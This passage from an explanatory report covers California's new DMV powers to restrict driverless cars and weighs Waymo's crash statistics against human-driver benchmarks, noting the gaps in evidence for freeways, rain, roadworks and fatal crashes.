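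The rules adopted on 28 April let the DMV order such a cut itself. It can also limit a company to certain areas, road types, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. In November it used this power to ban Waymo's driverless cars from freeways while letting its city service continue. A regulator with only drastic penalties may wait too long to use them, so the new options make early action more likely. The DMV could also restrict operation during school hours, as Austin's school district had to request.

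The rules also give the DMV more information. Companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and say whether several of their cars were stuck at once. Previously, the agency learned of such cases only from social media and the news. But a car that drives smoothly through a closed lane isn't stuck, and may not count as having a system failure either. The DMV would then depend on police officers, who can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. (The Assembly dates this power from 1 January 2026, but *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, gives 1 July.) The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

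To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data on how it has corrected the problem. For Waymo's freeway ban, useful data would include how many closures its cars have encountered with the new software and how many they entered. By the earlier formula, Waymo would need about 3,000 separate closures without an entry to show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000.

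## Do these failures mean the cars are less safe than human drivers?

For Waymo's cars on city streets, the answer is no. They have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, according to both the company and outside researchers. But this evidence doesn't cover freeways, where the cars entered closed lanes. There is also little evidence about deaths or driving in rain and roadworks. Other robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

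### Crash rates on city streets

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes it has to report to NHTSA with police records of human crashes in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the injury crashes, about 32% of the total, that people don't report to the police.

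| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, a standard method for counts, and they reflect chance variation but not errors in the human benchmark.

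Waymo's researchers used the same method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, and reported 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 92% fewer with pedestrians. At 271.3 million miles, the reductions are 96% and 93%. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes.

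The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction.

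The IIHS study still relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and its judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective. Two of its three researchers had written a checklist of research methods with Waymo staff. But the study used a different human benchmark and way of selecting crashes, so its similar result is good evidence that the reduction is real.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Human drivers in such crashes hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind.

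### Why rare failures barely change the average

Most driving is routine, and software has clear advantages there. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey points out that people can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. At junctions alone, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, compared with the 15 those cars had. An advantage that large in everyday traffic can outweigh many unusual failures.

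Some of those failures don't appear in crash data. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that NHTSA's data include no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, although the company's cars entered closed ramps there six times.

If Waymo's cars had made 13 similar mistakes on city streets and each had injured someone, its injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 196, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 81%. If all 13 had caused serious injuries, serious crashes would have risen from 3 to 16, and that reduction would have fallen from 95% to 72%. Waymo's record therefore depends on such mistakes remaining mostly harmless, which may be partly luck. None of the six Phoenix entries led to a crash, but even if they were independent, that result is compatible with a crash risk as high as 39% per entry.

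Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles rather than a single viral video. He is right about overall safety. Incident counts can also mislead. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. However, an average over ordinary miles can't show how well the cars recognise closed lanes.

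### How well does the human benchmark match?

The size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, partly because they included Oakland and other surrounding areas and didn't correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark more closely matches the dense areas where its cars drive, which have more crashes. But Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower benchmark. Across all five cities, removing the correction for unreported crashes would reduce Waymo's advantage in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%.

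Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and newer cars have better safety features. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, it had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference.

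Empty cars matter more because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside who could get hurt. In Jang's sample, 28% of the driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%, so empty cars probably don't explain most of the benefit.

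Speed and time of day are harder to match. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the records gave no limit for another 24% of the human crashes. Crashes on slower roads tend to be milder, which would make Waymo look better. Waymo also had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. This could be because its cars do more of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, in which case the comparison understates their advantage, or because they may do relatively badly in the dark. Waymo says it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data don't record it.

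The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs, instead of 82% lower. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive driver in simulations, but it says nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so it can't calculate their crash rate on real roads.

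### Storms and freeways

When Waymo suspends service in a storm, its record omits difficult miles that the human record includes. In the cities that IIHS studied, this can't explain much of the difference in crash rates, because only 4.9% of the human crashes happened on wet roads. Even if we removed all of those crashes but kept the miles that people drove in the wet, the human crash rate would fall only from 4.06 to 3.86 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%. The effect could be larger in a rainier city.

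Waymo had two wet-road crashes in the study, too few to show how well its cars drive in rain. The company says that using local crash data implicitly accounts for many driving conditions, but acknowledges that the cities in its comparison get little snow.

Freeways are a bigger gap because both Waymo and IIHS exclude them. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. According to Potter, it offered freeway rides in only five markets. Quartz (2026) says the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo has cited its safety record in earlier disputes, but fewer injuries on city streets don't show that its cars can handle a closed freeway lane.

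### How many miles are needed to compare deaths?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles may not settle whether the cars have fewer of them than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the scale of the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a fleet has no deaths in n miles, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n, by the same formula as for hazardous surprises. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it is at least as safe, a fleet would need to drive

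3 / 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. For 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, this would take about 12.5 years. Waymo now drives far more than such a fleet, with over 90 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone.

The US death rate has since risen and partly fallen back. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, and NHTSA estimated 1.20 for 2024. At the 2024 rate, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Waymo has driven that far, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo and falling into the road, where a passenger car hit the rider and drove off, according to the Tucson report. Waymo's software may have done nothing wrong, but the death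 still counts in this comparison because human crash statistics also include drivers who weren't at fault.

The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data provide a better benchmark. Human drivers on city streets were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

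Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Any fatal crashes would be among its three crashes with a serious injury or death, unless it couldn't obtain the police report. If there was one fatal crash in its 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 2.2. Two fatal crashes would raise the bound to 2.3 and three to 2.9, both above the human rate. Since a single crash could decide whether the difference is statistically significant, Waymo is right that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

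### New software and new cities

All these calculations treat Waymo's miles as if one unchanging system had driven them, but the company keeps replacing its software. Waymo replies that studies of other safety features also combine different versions, that recent miles make up a growing share of its total, and that it checks each release before using it.

Even after many miles of driving, a company's overall crash record can look good when its newest software release is less safe than earlier ones. Waymo's cars have about 0.011 serious crashes per million miles. Suppose a new release doubles that rate and drives 20 million miles. The chance of at least one serious crash would rise only from 20% to 36%, so the crash record would probably not show the change. A release as dangerous as the average human driver would be much more likely to show up in the record, because it would have about four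 serious crashes over that distance.

The results may not carry over to new cities either. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter, but its published comparison covers only five. Early results from a new city are unreliable. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers', based on only two Waymo crashes in about 555,000 miles. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in the city, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

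### Human drivers in rain and roadworks

People also drive worse in bad conditions, so a robotaxi in a storm should be compared with a person driving in the same storm. The US Federal Highway Administration classed 21% of crashes from 2007 to 2016 as weather-related, about 1.2 million a year. That share depends partly on how much people drive in bad weather, so it doesn't measure how much weather raises the risk. In a 2008 review of studies, Lin Qiu and Wilfrid Nixon estimated that rain raises the crash rate by about 70%.

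Roadworks are dangerous for human drivers too. In 2022, 891 people died in American work-zone crashes, about 2% of all road deaths, according to federal records. Asad Khattak and colleagues found in 2002 that crash rates on Californian freeways were about 20% higher during roadworks than before them.

Rain can raise a self-driving car's crash rate by a far larger factor than it raises human drivers' rate, and the car can still be safer overall. Suppose 5% of miles are wet, and rain raises the human rate of injury crashes by 70%. The table compares human drivers with two imaginary cars that both have Waymo's average injury-crash rate. Rain raises the first car's rate tenfold and the second's twentyfold.

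| Injury crashes per million miles | Dry roads | Wet roads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 3.6 | 6.2 | 3.77 |
| Tenfold increase in rain | 0.46 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Twentyfold increase in rain | 0.34 | 6.9 | 0.67 |

A car with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on average could be either safer or more dangerous than they are in the rain, so Waymo's overall figure can't show which is true of its cars.

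The crash-rate studies by Waymo and IIHS don't compare self-driving cars with human drivers separately in rain or roadworks, and Teoh and colleagues say they lacked the mileage data to do so. The closest attempt is a 2024 study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, which Jang summarises. It matched 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. Accidents involving automated vehicles were less likely than those involving human-driven ones in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. These figures are a poor guide to driverless cars because the data included cars with a human at the wheel.

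Waymo could publish its own mileage and crashes on wet roads. Human drivers' mileage on wet roads is harder to get, because official figures are annual averages that don't separate wet days from dry ones. Researchers could estimate it by combining hourly traffic counts with rainfall records.
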